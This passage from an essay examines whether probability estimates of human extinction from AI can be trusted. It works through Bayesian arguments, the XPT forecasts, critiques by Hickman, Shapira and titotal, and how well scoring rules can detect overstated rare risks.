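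The argument proves that credences should be consistent with each other, but not that they are accurate. Credences of 3% for extinction and 97% for survival are consistent, but so are 0.38% and 99.62%, or 90% and 10%. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from someone who held any of these pairs, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one to another.

It also assumes that people are willing to name a price. Shapira offered Chugg a bet on the coming US presidential election in which Chugg would risk $10 to win $1,000, and Chugg agreed that he would take either side. Anyone who would do so gives each candidate at least about a 1% chance. Chugg also granted that he would refuse at some point if the $1,000 kept shrinking, and that a person could calculate a figure from this. He insists only that this figure is a very different kind of quantity from one a statistician gets from data. Their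 remaining disagreement is more about how seriously to take the number than about whether it exists.

A theorem by the physicist Richard Cox supports a similar conclusion without relying on betting. It shows that a person's degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability if they are numbers and meet certain conditions of reasonableness. Masrani responds that the result binds only those who accept its assumptions, including that a number can represent a belief. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that theorems like those of Cox and de Finetti show only that some probabilistic model exists for a given problem, not that a useful one does. He was writing about automated reasoning and models of the mind, but the point also applies to forecasting, since a consistent set of beliefs about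 AI can still be useless for predicting anything.

### One number or a range

Philosophers who accept credences still disagree about whether each one has to be a single number. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that when evidence is thin or ambiguous, a precise credence is more specific than the evidence supports. He thinks a rational person may then have a set of probabilities instead. On this view, Alexander's fair coin gets exactly 50%, while his coin of entirely unknown bias may get a range as wide as 0% to 100%.

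Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that credences should be single numbers. He imagines two bets on the same claim, offered one straight after the other:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with a single credence never does, because Bet A looks good to anyone whose credence in the claim is below 60%, and Bet B to anyone whose credence is above 40%. But for a person whose credence runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so they may turn down Bet A and then Bet B. Elga argues that no satisfactory rule allows people to have such ranges and also stops them from passing up the $5. Defenders of ranges can reply that this is a problem about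 how to choose, and that it doesn't make the evidence more precise.

One Astral Codex Ten reader suggested a practical version of the range, in which a forecaster states the odds at which they would bet for an event and the odds at which they would bet against it. The wider the gap, the less they claim to know. The forecaster still has to commit to odds they would bet at, but the gap shows how little they know, which a single 50% does not.

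A footnote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why the dispute matters for extinction forecasts. Scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a forecaster's belief is a single value, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is usually a wide range. A forecaster with a range of values in mind has an incentive to report the mean, although the median may be closer to what people understand by a true belief. Suppose a forecaster considers risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%, nearly all of it due to the highest value. The mean is the right figure for a single bet, but a listener who hears only "3.4%" will not guess that the forecaster thinks the risk is probably 0.1% or less.

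### Agreement on the principle

During the November debate, Shapira told his guests that Kapoor rejected assigning probabilities to future events without good statistics. The guests had not heard of Kapoor, but they liked the idea. The essay's position is more limited. Narayanan and Kapoor "largely agree" with Alexander on the principle and object only to basing policy on current extinction estimates.

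Alexander's defence therefore leaves most of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim unanswered. He shows that a 20% chance of extinction can have a definite meaning for the person who states it, and Ramsey and de Finetti explain how to keep that figure consistent with the person's other beliefs, but none of them gives anyone else a reason to adopt it. Alexander himself says that a probability does not show how much evidence supports it, and that anyone who cares should ask. Narayanan and Kapoor ask on behalf of the people whose freedom a policy would restrict, and they find no method behind the estimates.

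The two sides disagree about how much informed opinion is worth. Alexander thinks that Bengio, or Sam Altman of OpenAI, knows more about AI than most people or has thought about it for longer, so the public gains from hearing their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such expertise extends to predicting extinction. The disagreement depends on whether knowing a lot about AI makes a person better at predicting where it will lead, which the philosophy of probability can't settle.

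## Direct replies from a forecaster and a Bayesian debater

Molly Hickman and Liron Shapira answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by name in August 2024. Hickman argued that probabilities are useful even for unprecedented events, while Shapira argued that the essay misunderstands what a probability is.

Before joining Metaculus, Hickman worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, the research she was defending, though she wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that numbers are a better way to communicate than phrases, help people reason when there is no clear reference class, and make it easier to hold people to account. Only the third claim bears directly on whether anyone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate, which is what the essay disputes.

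### Words, numbers and a cyberattack

Hickman first argues that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer language. She reproduces a chart from the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer, who asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them and got widely different answers. She says Narayanan and Kapoor invite the same confusion by describing a risk as "negligible".

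Hickman slightly misstates the argument. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", without taking a view on how large the risk is. Her objections to two other claims in its conclusion are stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. They also recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and she asks what range. A reader had already made a related objection in the comments, arguing that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim about restrictions in a later essay, but in this one they gave neither a number nor evidence for what is itself a forecast about existential risk.

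Numbers cause misunderstandings too. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that people who hear a p(doom) on the news often take it for an estimate of how likely the disaster is, when it only measures how strongly the speaker believes in it. One of its examples is an investment strategist who told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50. Giving a percentage instead of saying "unlikely" makes the size of the estimate clear, but listeners still can't tell where it came from.

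Hickman uses two imaginary people who disagree about AI to show the benefit of numbers. Both say they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack caused huge disruption and shut down the US power grid for a day. The first three rows of the table give her figures, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI, before any attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |
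| Chance of such an attack | 1% | 80% |
| Existential risk if the attack happens | 1 in 1,000 | 10.2% |
| Implied existential risk if it doesn't happen | below zero | 9.2% |

A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold with and without the attack, weighted by how likely they think the attack is. The second person's estimates meet this requirement. An 80% chance of moving to 10.2% accounts for 8.16 percentage points of their current 10%. The other 1.84 points must come from the 20% chance of no attack, so their estimate in that case would be 9.2%.

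The first person fails it. A 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000, which is ten times their entire estimate of 1 in a million. To be consistent, their estimate could rise to at most 1 in 10,000 after an attack, and only if they thought a catastrophe was impossible without an attack. Hickman also calls their change "a 10x update", although it is a thousandfold rise. A tenfold rise, to 1 in 100,000, would have been consistent, so she may have written the wrong figure.

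Hickman's point holds despite the slip, because with the corrected figure the two people's reactions would still show that one of them expects such attacks and the other doesn't. The slip also illustrates an advantage of numbers that she doesn't mention, since nobody could have found an inconsistency if the first person had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely". But someone has to check the numbers, and the only correction in the comments below her post concerned a repeated paragraph. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that it takes a lot of quantitative training to handle very small numbers correctly. Hickman worked in forecasting and still made this mistake, so policymakers without that training can hardly expect to avoid similar ones.

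### Nuclear escalation and the invasion of Ukraine

Hickman's second argument draws on the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who wrote for Metaculus in 2023 about the risk of nuclear escalation. Forecasters have one historical case of nuclear weapons being used in war and several close calls to go on. By her account, Acton compared their task to forecasting the 2024 US presidential election using only the results of the four elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804.

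Acton still thought the attempt worthwhile because it leads forecasters to ask narrower questions, such as how much the danger would rise if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea, or how likely further escalation would be if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Hickman wants people to treat AI the same way, and asks how their estimate would change if China seized control of chip manufacturing in Taiwan. The question is useful partly because even the direction of the change is unclear. Losing those factories could slow AI progress, or it could start a race in which governments neglect safety. But an analyst can ask the question and learn from the answers without first settling on an overall probability of extinction.

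Hickman's main evidence is a Metaculus question, opened on 11 December 2021, about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Hickman contrasts the forecasts with news coverage from about the same time. The Brier scores in the last column are not in her post.

| Date of forecast | In the news | Metaculus forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
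| 15 December 2021 | *Foreign Policy*: past attacks suggest Moscow probably won't move | 34% | 0.44 |
| 28 January 2022 | President Biden: a "distinct possibility" | 45% | 0.30 |
| 11 February 2022 | Al Jazeera, two days earlier: Russia will not invade | 70% | 0.09 |

The Metaculus figures are easier to follow than the headlines, and they moved in the right direction, but their accuracy is harder to judge. The first two forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and the third came less than two weeks before the invasion. Still, 34% may have been a reasonable forecast in December, since about a third of events given that probability should happen. Someone who said 90% in December would have scored 0.01, but might have been an alarmist who happened to be right. A single outcome can't distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, and Hickman picked this question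 after she knew the answer.

The case gives even less support to estimates of extinction. Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, and forecasters could follow its troop movements week by week. The *Foreign Policy* headline shows that analysts could use past attacks as a reference class, although those attacks misled them. The invasion came 75 days after the question opened and settled it beyond dispute. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no earlier case, agree far less about which news is relevant, and cannot expect an outcome that would let them correct themselves.

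Hickman also uses Ukraine to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the XPT might produce different numbers if someone repeated it. She replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because forecasts ought to change as evidence arrives. She is right about that, but she quotes only half of their sentence. In the other half, they say that the numbers might also change if the organisers framed the questions differently, and a change of that kind would give a government no new information about AI.

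People gave much lower probabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey when it asked for odds instead of percentages. The blogger titotal notes that the version with odds also included examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. He attributes the lower answers to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. It isn't obvious which version is more misleading, because asking for a percentage may steer people towards answers above 1%.

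Hickman accepts that people's estimates vary with their view of the world, and compares a crowd of forecasters to an ensemble model, which combines the results of many models. The method of combining estimates matters a great deal when the numbers are small. Her two imaginary people give estimates of one in a million and 10%, and the ordinary average of these is about 5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is about 0.03%, roughly 160 times lower. For 34% and 70%, the lowest and highest Ukraine forecasts in the table, the two methods give 52% and 49%. An official can ignore the choice of method for an ordinary political question, but for extinction it could determine whether the combined estimate looks alarming.

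### Accountability and Hickman's concessions

Hickman's third argument is that forecasts put people's reputations at stake. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, she says, perhaps nobody should trust them when they call it hype. If Metaculus is right about the pace of progress more often than others, that suggests its forecasters understand what drives that progress. She thinks these track records will also help people choose a reference class for AI, which might resemble search engines, which save time and don't threaten anyone's survival, nuclear weapons, which require a global response, or something in between.

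Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records matter for AI milestones. The disagreement is over whether success in forecasting milestones supports forecasts of extinction, and Hickman's analogies to search engines and nuclear weapons show why this is difficult to settle. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that AI systems will pass a series of hard exams. That result is equally likely whether AI is a much better search engine or is on its way to becoming as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so it gives no reason to prefer either analogy. Better evidence would come from forecasts on which the analogies differ, such as whether AI systems resist human control in practice, or whether developers can reliably stop them when they do.

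Hickman concedes more than her title suggests. She says that much of the value of these exercises for policymakers lies in identifying the precursors of a catastrophe and the scenarios to avoid, and that the details of the distribution of p(doom) forecasts matter less. She would rather ask how much risk a policymaker will tolerate and which actions are most likely to prevent a disaster. She acknowledges that intervening in AI development has downsides, and takes no position on what governments should do. In a comment under the post, she adds that single-number forecasts don't express people's models of the world very well.

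These concessions bring her close to the essay, whose authors also want forecasters to explain their reasoning. They are harder to reconcile with her emphasis on how much risk a policymaker will accept. A minister who will tolerate at most a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1%. The XPT medians for AI experts and superforecasters fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the details she sets aside would determine whether the minister finds the risk acceptable.

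Her comment about point forecasts has support from outside the exchange. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) grants that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on catastrophic AI risk, but points out that governments can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

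### Shapira and the asteroid comparison

Shapira makes no such concessions. In the notes to his Doom Debates episode, he writes that the essay adds nothing to the debate except an example of a common mistake about Bayesian reasoning, which he calls "the one true epistemology". Early in the episode he discusses the difference between inductive and deductive probability, then spends about ten minutes on frequentism. He spends nearly twelve minutes, the longest chapter, on the comparison between asteroids and AI, and less than five on the XPT.

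The essay divides estimates into inductive, deductive and subjective ones, but Bayesians in general can object that one calculation can involve all three kinds of reasoning. A person starts with an initial estimate, called a prior, which may rest on judgement. They use a theory to work out how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then revise the estimate based on the evidence they observe. The asteroid calculation fits this description too, because someone still has to judge that the trend among small impacts continues up to sizes nobody has seen.

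Narayanan and Kapoor nearly accept this, since their asteroid example combines induction with deduction. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that anyone assessing a risk must allow for the possibility that the assessment is wrong. They call this reasonable, but conclude that forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice can only guess, because no model can calculate the probability of its own failure.

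That conclusion also applies to asteroids. Suppose a physical model puts the risk of extinction from an impact this century at one in a million. Suppose an astronomer then guesses that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Those guesses add another one in a million, so half of the final estimate comes from judgement, which weakens the essay's case for treating asteroids as an exception.

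But Bayes' rule also shows why the difference between asteroids and AI matters. Suppose two people give the same claim prior probabilities of 0.1% and 10%, and both then see the same evidence:

| Strength of the evidence | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 10% |
| Twice as likely if the claim is true | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true | 91% | 99.9% |

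Strong evidence brings people with different priors close to agreement, while weak evidence leaves them almost as far apart as before. Astronomers have strong evidence about how often asteroids hit the Earth. The XPT participants had no such evidence about AI, and their estimates hardly moved after months of argument. A Bayesian can reject the essay's three categories and still accept its claim that estimates of AI risk mostly reflect people's priors. Correcting the essay's epistemology would not give a government any more reason to choose 10% over 0.1%.

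titotal points out another weakness in the comparison. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but the risk to humanity also depends on whether people could deflect it and whether anyone would survive the impact. There is no reliable data on whether people could deflect it. titotal takes this as a reason to be less certain about both the asteroid and AI estimates, not as a defence of the AI estimates.

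### Where past data run out

titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* was online by 22 May 2026, nearly two years after Hickman and Shapira replied. It starts from a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The essay makes a more detailed case against relying on past data than Narayanan and Kapoor do, because it examines a danger for which there is plenty.

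That danger is terrorism, for which researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. They found that deaths per attack follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. titotal extends the trend to an attack that kills everyone alive and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction within 50 years. He advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the data cover only about three orders of magnitude, from small attacks to those with thousands of deaths, and the calculation extends the trend by another seven. If the trend curved very slightly downwards, the estimate could fall a thousandfold or more.

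The slope is also unstable, since the exponent that sets it varied between 1.5 and 3 within the 50 years. titotal doesn't calculate the effect, but over seven orders of magnitude those two exponents give answers that differ by a factor of about 30 billion. This explains more precisely than the essay does why a reference class can work for car accidents and fail for extinction. A small error in the trend stays small for an insurer, who estimates the chance of events like those already in the records, but becomes enormous when a forecaster has to extend the trend far beyond the records to reach extinction. Asteroid forecasts are more reliable because the records are richer and physics constrains the trend, whereas AI has no comparable records.

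Academic specialists in existential risk describe the problem similarly. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls such quantification speculative, partly because the danger tends to come from hard-to-model interactions between social, environmental and economic systems. The paper goes on to compare the available methods, and doesn't conclude that researchers should stop quantifying these hazards.

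Dividing the problem into steps may not help either. titotal recalls that in August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had identified six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But the stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he first appeared. An 80% chance at each stage would have given 26%. Estimates of AI risk often multiply the probabilities of several steps in the same way, which compounds any errors in them.

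titotal also describes a mistake in the opposite direction, called humility bias. He imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to give the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt catastrophically within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. A modest-sounding answer can be a very large overestimate, because most conceivable disasters are far less likely than 5%.

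This is a fair warning to anyone who arrives at a p(doom) by avoiding extremes. But readers can see Ed's mistake only because volcanologists have a figure to compare with his. There is no such figure for AI, so the story doesn't show that 5% is too high. The other biases titotal lists include some that may make people overestimate the danger, such as the influence of killer-robot films, and some that may make them underestimate it, such as the habit of expecting life to go on as normal. These reasons give more support to the essay's claim that the estimates are unreliable than to its suspicion that they are inflated.

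A later post by the same blogger does argue that they are inflated, which matters for Hickman's claim about asteroids. Hickman grants that forecasters can probably agree on a base rate for asteroid impacts and that the estimate won't change much. But she argues that a robust case for a very unlikely event is less relevant to decisions than "a rich body of speculative cases" for larger risks such as AI. This assumes that the risk from AI is larger, which is disputed.

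In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (11 June 2026), titotal gave a reason to distrust rankings of this kind. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 1% and another 0.25%. If an analyst estimates the first at 1.1% but the second at 2%, eight times too high, the less likely threat ranks higher. The threat at the top of a list of uncertain estimates is likely to be there partly because of error, and the least understood threats gain the most from such errors. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

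To find out how large the effect might be, titotal simulated an analyst who ranked 100 threats. The true risks followed a power law, and each estimate was typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the analyst overestimated the top-ranked threat by a factor of 60,000.

Most of that factor comes from the assumptions. In the model, nine out of ten threats have true risks within a factor of ten of each other, while the errors are much larger, so a threat's rank depends mostly on its error. The largest of 100 random errors of this size averages about a 100,000-fold overestimate, which is close to the simulation's result. The effect would be smaller if the true risks differed more, or if the analyst lowered the most uncertain estimates before ranking them. titotal acknowledges that the 60,000 could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

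Using a power law for the true risks also brings back the problem of reference classes. titotal justifies the choice by listing other dangers that roughly follow one, including earthquakes, wildfires, war deaths and asteroid impacts. He admits that this is "not a super strong argument", because those power laws each cover events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, whereas his model covers different kinds of threat. Past earthquakes and wildfires are no closer to extinction from AI than the reference classes Narayanan and Kapoor rejected. Their objection to using such classes to show that the risk is high also applies when a sceptic uses one to show that it is low.

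## Can a track record reveal that someone overstates rare risks?

A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory to support an extinction estimate can still point to a good record on other questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is not enough. They imagine forecaster A, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, and forecaster B, who puts it at one in a million. A has the better record, but they argue that A may be slightly better at everyday questions and still overstate rare risks by orders of magnitude. They claim that no scoring rule penalises this habit enough, and that it is "simply empirically undetectable".

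### What the scores penalise

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that there are infinitely many such rules, and that they differ in how heavily they penalise errors at different points on the probability scale. The Brier score penalises a given error equally across the scale, while the logarithmic score penalises a small error about 25 times as much near 1% as near 50%.

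Even so, both scores are lenient towards people who overstate rare risks. The penalties in this table follow from the scores' definitions:

| True chance | Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Overstating a rare risk ten thousandfold lowers a forecaster's expected score less than being ten percentage points off on a coin toss. Understating a risk can lower it far more. Someone who gives an event zero probability gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks partly for this reason and partly because it is more sensitive than the Brier score at low probabilities.

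### Forecasters F and G

To show how hard it can be to detect overstated rare risks, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two more forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they generously assume that both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability, while G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. F is better by design, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

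A footnote gives the calculation for any floor ε, where ε is 0.01 in the example:

1. The floor only matters for events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to order ε² and ε³.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
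5. F's advantage stands out only when it is much larger than that standard deviation, which requires N to be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With a 1% floor, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. These figures are, if anything, too low for the situation the essay describes, because its footnote leaves out constant factors. With those included, the average advantage is ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score, and the totals rise to about two billion and two trillion forecasts.

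Luck is a problem even in ordinary forecasting. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs tournaments in which people forecast World Cup football matches. He won in 2010 by 0.002 on the Brier score, but concludes that he was probably lucky. He estimates that over 64 matches, a winner would need a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster.

### The same questions for both

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that readers may "quibble with the assumptions", but the assumption that forecasters F and G predict different events changes the answer enormously. Luck affects each forecaster's record separately, so F's tiny advantage has to be detectable despite the random variation in both records.

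*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) describes the usual tournament design, in which all contestants answer the same questions. Differences between their scores then show who is better at estimating probabilities, even though nobody knows the true ones. Comparing records on different questions is unreliable, partly because people can improve their average Brier score by choosing what to answer, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves. For example, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly.

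If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so luck on 99% of the questions affects their scores equally and cancels out. On the remaining 1%, the difference between their logarithmic scores has a mean of ε/4 and a variance of about ε/4. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the mean difference must be 1.645 times its standard error. That requires about 10.8/ε of these rare-event questions, or roughly 1,100. Since only one question in a hundred is of this kind, the whole set would need about 110,000 questions.

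The table compares the essay's figures with these variants. Only the first row comes from the essay.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, as rounded in the essay | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for F and G, with constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both, true chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same for both, all true chances below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

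The Brier score's apparent disadvantage also disappears, because it shrinks both F's advantage and the random variation in the difference between the two people's scores. MacKay's formula for comparing two people on the same questions gives the same result.

These figures are approximate because they assume that the total difference in scores follows a bell curve. Only five or six events would occur among 1,100 such questions, too few for the curve to fit well. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 questions. A large forecasting project could ask either number of questions, but not a hundred million.

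An organiser could even test G's forecasts without F's. G gives a probability of 1% on each of the 1,100 questions and so expects 11 events, about twice as many as would occur.

The test is easier if the true chances are close to zero. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none happens, that is evidence that a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance was overstating the risk. For the two XPT medians for AI extinction, equally strong evidence would take about 100 events if the forecaster always said 3%, and nearly 800 if the forecaster always said 0.38%. The questions have to be independent, since 300 questions about the same financial crisis might all turn out the same way.

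But a single event can reverse the result. If something happens that A called 1% likely and B called one in a million, B's logarithmic score falls 9.2 points further than A's. B would need more than 900 questions with no event to make up the difference.

Organisers must also choose the rare-event questions before they know the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging people only on the extreme events that occurred encourages them to exaggerate. G would beat F every time on a list of rare disasters that happened, because G never gave any of them less than 1%. A fair test could use every question on which at least one forecaster gave a probability of 1% or less.

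G's bias is therefore hard to see in an overall score, but anyone who asks enough questions about rare events can detect it. A different scoring formula would not help much. MacKay describes one for earthquakes that pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave that no earthquake would happen, and deducts a penalty if one does. Someone who says 1 in 10 when the true chance is below one in a million loses almost a tenth of their pay each time. But for a forecaster who never goes below 1%, the expected loss is almost the same as under the logarithmic score.

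### What statisticians say about tails

Brehmer and Strokorb proved a related limit before the essay appeared, in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019). They showed that expected scores cannot reliably distinguish between forecasts that differ in certain features of the extreme tail, such as the extreme value index, which describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. This holds even when forecasters report an entire probability distribution.

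This theorem is the closest formal support for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, but it doesn't establish the claim. The theorem concerns the far end of a distribution, such as the chance of ever-heavier rainfall, whereas G's error is a fixed minimum probability in yes-or-no forecasts. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) also objects that the same reasoning would rule out using scores to judge ordinary properties such as variance. It argues that the real limit is the data, since no score can assess a part of the range with no observations.

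*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends the negative theorem but offers a separate test of whether forecasts of extreme events are reliable. Forecasts can pass ordinary calibration tests and still fail this one. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about overall track records, but not their claim that the bias is undetectable.

### Records at low probabilities

Most forecasting tournaments have not asked the questions this test needs. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments that identified superforecasters asked about events that the question writers judged 10% to 90% likely. Organisers avoided near-certainties because almost everyone would get them right. If the true chances stayed within that range, F and G would have identical records however long such a tournament ran. The essay's conclusion is therefore stronger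 for the records that made superforecasters famous than its arithmetic suggests.

Tetlock and his co-authors largely concede this. They were answering Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" when applied to rare and extreme events. Tetlock's group expects the benefits of its training methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and says that nobody had tested whether the methods produce teams that can handle tail risks. They also describe opponents' objection that it might take centuries to discover who is well calibrated on rare events. They still don't accept that people should stop estimating, because governments cannot prepare fully for every imaginable disaster and have to set priorities, which already involves judging which disasters are more likely.

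Some data from ordinary questions are consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined 202 Metaculus forecasters and separated events with a fixed date from events that could happen at any time before a deadline, as extinction could before 2100. The paper found that forecasts of deadline events were systematically too high. When forecasters said 25%, deadline events happened only 17.1% of the time, compared with 23.2% for fixed-date events.

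The comparison is limited because the analysis covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, and B's estimate lies outside that range. At 25%, the forecasts were about one and a half times too high, not thousands of times. The paper's proposed explanation is that forecasters want their reward soon. A deadline question of this kind can resolve early only if the event happens, so impatient forecasters have a reason to lean towards yes. That reason does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the reward.

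Even a large test on rare events would not settle whether a forecaster overstates the risk of extinction from AI. If someone said 1% about every remote danger out of habit, 300 questions on which nothing happened would reveal it. But another person might be accurate about floods, epidemics and volcanic eruptions and still overstate or understate the danger from AI. Asking each year whether AI has caused human extinction would not help, because anyone alive to record the answer would record "no". Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes therefore still holds after their arithmetic is corrected. Success on other rare events would make a forecaster's extinction estimate more credible, but how much more depends on how similar those events are to extinction from AI.

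### Should forecasters report the high end of their range?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules give forecasters a reason to raise their estimates. The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events severely and overestimates only lightly. They conclude that a forecaster with a range of estimates should rationally report "the higher end".

The penalty for understating a rare risk is much larger than the penalty for overstating it, but it is also much less likely to apply. Suppose B believes that an event has a one-in-a-million chance. Reporting 1% instead would reduce B's penalty by 9.2 points if the event happened, which is worth about 0.000009 points on average. It would add about 0.01 points in the almost certain case that nothing happened. By B's own estimate, the expected loss from exaggerating is about a thousand times the expected gain.

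The same reasoning applies when the forecaster is unsure. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is 2.8%, and the median lies between 0.1% and 1%. If they report a probability q, their expected logarithmic score is m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q), where m is the mean of the four values. The formula contains the mean but not the separate values, and the score is highest when q equals m:

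| Reported probability | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | −0.164 |
| 2.8% | −0.127 |
| 10% | −0.166 |

Reporting the top of the range is about as bad as reporting 0.3%. The Brier score also rewards reporting the mean.

A bettor would use the mean too. Imagine four urns of 10,000 balls each, containing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 black balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws one ball. Of the 40,000 balls, 1,111 are black, so the chance of drawing a black one is 2.8%. A ticket that pays $1 for a black ball is worth 2.8 cents, although it would be worth a cent or less with three of the four urns.

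According to the essay's own footnote on means and medians, forecasters have an incentive to report the mean. This contradicts the sentence the footnote is attached to. The median may convey a forecaster's view better, but the mean is not an exaggeration, because events like this will happen 2.8% of the time if the forecaster's range is right.

Taleb makes a similar argument against psychologists who report that people overestimate rare dangers. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he points out that estimates of events such as floods and tornadoes are subject to error, and that allowing for this error raises the estimate. He also suggests that people may be considering how severe such events can be. On this view, some people who seem to overestimate these dangers are reasonably allowing for the chance that their figures are wrong.

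The mean still depends on the forecaster's weights, which no track record can check. Nearly all of the 2.8% comes from the one-in-four weight on 10%. If the forecaster cut that weight to one in twenty and divided the rest equally among the other three values, the mean would fall below 0.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a stronger case if they argued that forecasters have no good evidence for choosing between those weights.

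Forecasters may also care about something other than their expected score. MacKay notes that a proper scoring rule stops being proper when the reward is not proportional to the score, as in a winner-takes-all contest. People who are behind near the end of a tournament make more extreme forecasts to try to win, while those in the lead play safe. A forecaster might overstate a tiny probability for fear of one humiliating failure, or understate it to win a contest about rare events, because the events probably won't happen. A forecaster who cared only about scores they would live to see should report a zero probability of extinction.

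Some scholars want tournaments to punish underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this. They want forecasters to supply unbiased estimates and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, Karger and his colleagues would rather educate them than distort the forecasts.

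### Predicting other forecasters

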